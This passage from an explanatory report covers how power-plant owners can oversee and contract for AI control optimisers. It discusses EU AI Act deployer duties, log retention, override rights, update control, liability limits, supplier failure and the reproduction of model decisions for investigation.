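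Article 26 applies to the deployer, the company that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, suspend its use if a serious risk appears, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell affected workers about the system before introducing it.

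These articles set no staffing level. A supervisor who receives 36 approval requests an hour may have the training and authority the Act requires but lack the time to use them. A fair reading of "effective" oversight would also require enough time, and the owner could use the unannounced drills described earlier to show that supervisors have it.

Six months of logs may also be too little. In the earlier example of slow drift, the error took 30 weeks to use up the 3 °C safety margin. By then, a company that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the first four weeks. Keeping logs for several years costs almost nothing. An optimiser that runs every ten minutes completes 52,560 cycles a year. If each cycle's record took up 100 kilobytes, a year's logs would fill about 5 gigabytes.

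None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to electricity supply, and the later one to AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety laws. Systems in use before the duties begin generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly. An owner who buys an optimiser in 2026 should therefore specify in the contract who will check whether a major retraining counts as a significant design change, and who will pay for compliance if it does.

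An owner can also take on the supplier's duties by accident. If a company changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high risk, the Act treats that company as the provider. This could happen at a plant that bought software to flag worn bearings for the maintenance team and later relied on it to trip the turbine.

### What the supplier contract has to settle

For most owners, supplier contracts will affect daily operation more than the AI Act will. The right to override the AI deserves the clearest wording. Any operator on shift should be able to turn the AI off without asking the supplier, and nobody should lose money for doing so in good faith.

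Payment terms can undermine that right. Suppose a supplier guarantees a fuel saving only if the AI runs for 95 percent of the year. A plant that runs continuously could then turn the AI off for 438 hours a year without losing the guarantee. The practice schedule in the earlier example, with 20 operators each running the plant without AI for four hours a quarter, would use 320 of those hours, leaving 118 for times when operators doubt the software. A better contract would not count practice, tests or safety overrides toward the 438 hours.

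The plant's owner should have ownership of its data and keep a copy in a format that other software can read. The supplier will usually keep ownership of the model, which is reasonable because the model may have cost a lot to develop and may contain lessons from other customers. But the owner needs the right to have every version preserved, and to have it rerun after a fault. The owner also needs logs that show the inputs, the AI's output, the setpoint that the conventional control system accepted, and any action by an operator. If only the supplier holds these records, it controls the evidence in a dispute about its product.

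The contract should give the owner advance notice of updates, the right to refuse them, and a way to return to the previous version. It should also specify what happens if the owner refuses an update. A supplier can fairly decline responsibility for a security weakness it offered to fix months ago, but it should not be able to withdraw all support because the owner wanted to test a new model through one summer first.

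Confidentiality terms also need limits. Proposed Part 57 would prohibit employment agreements that stop workers from reporting safety concerns to the NRC, and would also protect employees of contractors and subcontractors. Owners of other plants could copy this rule into their contracts so that a supplier's engineer who finds a dangerous fault can warn every affected plant.

### Who pays for an outage

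Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees and exclude lost revenue. Suppose an AI controller costs an illustrative $100,000 a year and the supplier accepts liability up to that amount, including for lost output. An idle 500 MW plant loses $180,000 a day at the ordinary prices used earlier, so the limit covers about 13 hours. If a bad setpoint damages the turbine and stops the plant for a month, the owner loses $5.4 million, not counting repairs, and recovers less than 2 percent of it.

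Owners want a higher limit, but the supplier would struggle to afford one. If such a failure had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected cost would be $54,000 a year, more than half the fee. A fault shared by ten customers could lead to $54 million in claims at once, which a small software company could not pay regardless of its contract. Insurance is more useful than an unlimited promise from a company that cannot pay, provided the policy covers software errors and multiple claims from one cause.

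A sensible contract would divide losses according to what each side controls. The supplier would pay more when its update or model caused the loss, and the owner would pay when it ignored a warning, disabled a limit or neglected a sensor. Many failures will have both kinds of cause, such as when a sensor reads low and the AI has no check for it. For these, the contract needs a way to divide the loss without years of argument, such as an independent engineer whose decision both sides agree in advance to accept.

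The contract does not bind people outside the plant. A family whose house floods can sue the owner, the supplier or both, depending on local law. In the EU, a revised product liability directive will treat software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 as a product. People harmed by defective software will be able to claim for injury and for damage to private property. A power company can't use the directive to recover the cost of a turbine or lost output, so those claims still depend on the contract.

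### If the supplier withdraws

A supplier may go bankrupt, drop a product or lose permission to trade with a country. Losing an optimiser this way should not be an emergency, because the plant would keep running on conventional control. At the $30 an hour saved in the earlier example, six months without the optimiser would cost about $131,000.

Some owners ask the supplier to deposit its software with a third party, which releases it to them if the supplier fails. The deposit must include the trained model, the tools for running it and instructions that another engineer has tested. Even then, an owner without AI engineers may be unable to maintain the software safely. Such an owner would often be better off with the right to keep using the last version for a year, with no connection to the supplier, while choosing a replacement.

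Losing a contractor that runs the plant remotely is far more serious. The owner can't replace experienced operators in a month, and the contractor's staff may be the only people who know the plant's recurring faults. The contract should therefore require long notice, perhaps two years, and let the owner hire some of the operators if the contractor fails. The owner could also keep a few of its own staff on the rota throughout. This would cost more than a contract clause, but the owner would still have people who know the plant if the contractor went bankrupt.

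### Answering for decisions nobody can examine

The owner or licence holder mostly remains legally responsible, however much work it outsources. Under proposed Part 57, a company would need the NRC's written consent to transfer its licence or control of it, and would have to give the NRC complete and accurate information about anything material. The NRC could act against a supplier for deliberate misconduct, but that provision would not cover an honest mistake in a model.

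An owner can therefore remain legally responsible for decisions that it can't examine. It can pay compensation for a failure without understanding the cause, but to explain the failure and prevent another, it needs evidence and someone who can interpret that evidence.

A learned model may change every month and has no complete list of rules to consult, which may justify holding it to a higher standard than other equipment that owners already depend on without fully understanding. Few power companies can read the software inside a turbine's speed controller, for example, but that software usually stays the same for long periods, and its maker can state in advance how it will respond.

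The owner can learn a lot about a decision without understanding every number inside the model, by rerunning it with the saved version and changing one input at a time. Suppose the AI raised the steam setpoint just before a fault, while an air-temperature sensor was reading 10 °C too low. If the model gives a safe setpoint when an engineer enters the correct temperature, the sensor was probably the main cause. If it still gives the dangerous one, the problem is in the model or in the limits around it. The owner can't run this test if the supplier has overwritten the old version.

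Someone other than the supplier has to judge the result. This matters most when one company provides both the AI and the remote operators, because it would otherwise investigate its own software and staff. If ten plants shared an independent engineer at an illustrative $200,000 a year, the cost would be $20,000 per plant, less than a tenth of what the optimiser in the earlier example would save each plant in a year of continuous running.

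An owner can check in advance whether its supplier could provide the records that an accident investigation would need. Once a year, the owner's engineer could pick an ordinary decision the AI made several months earlier and ask the supplier to reproduce it from the saved model and inputs. If the supplier can't do so within a week, the owner should switch the AI off until the supplier can.
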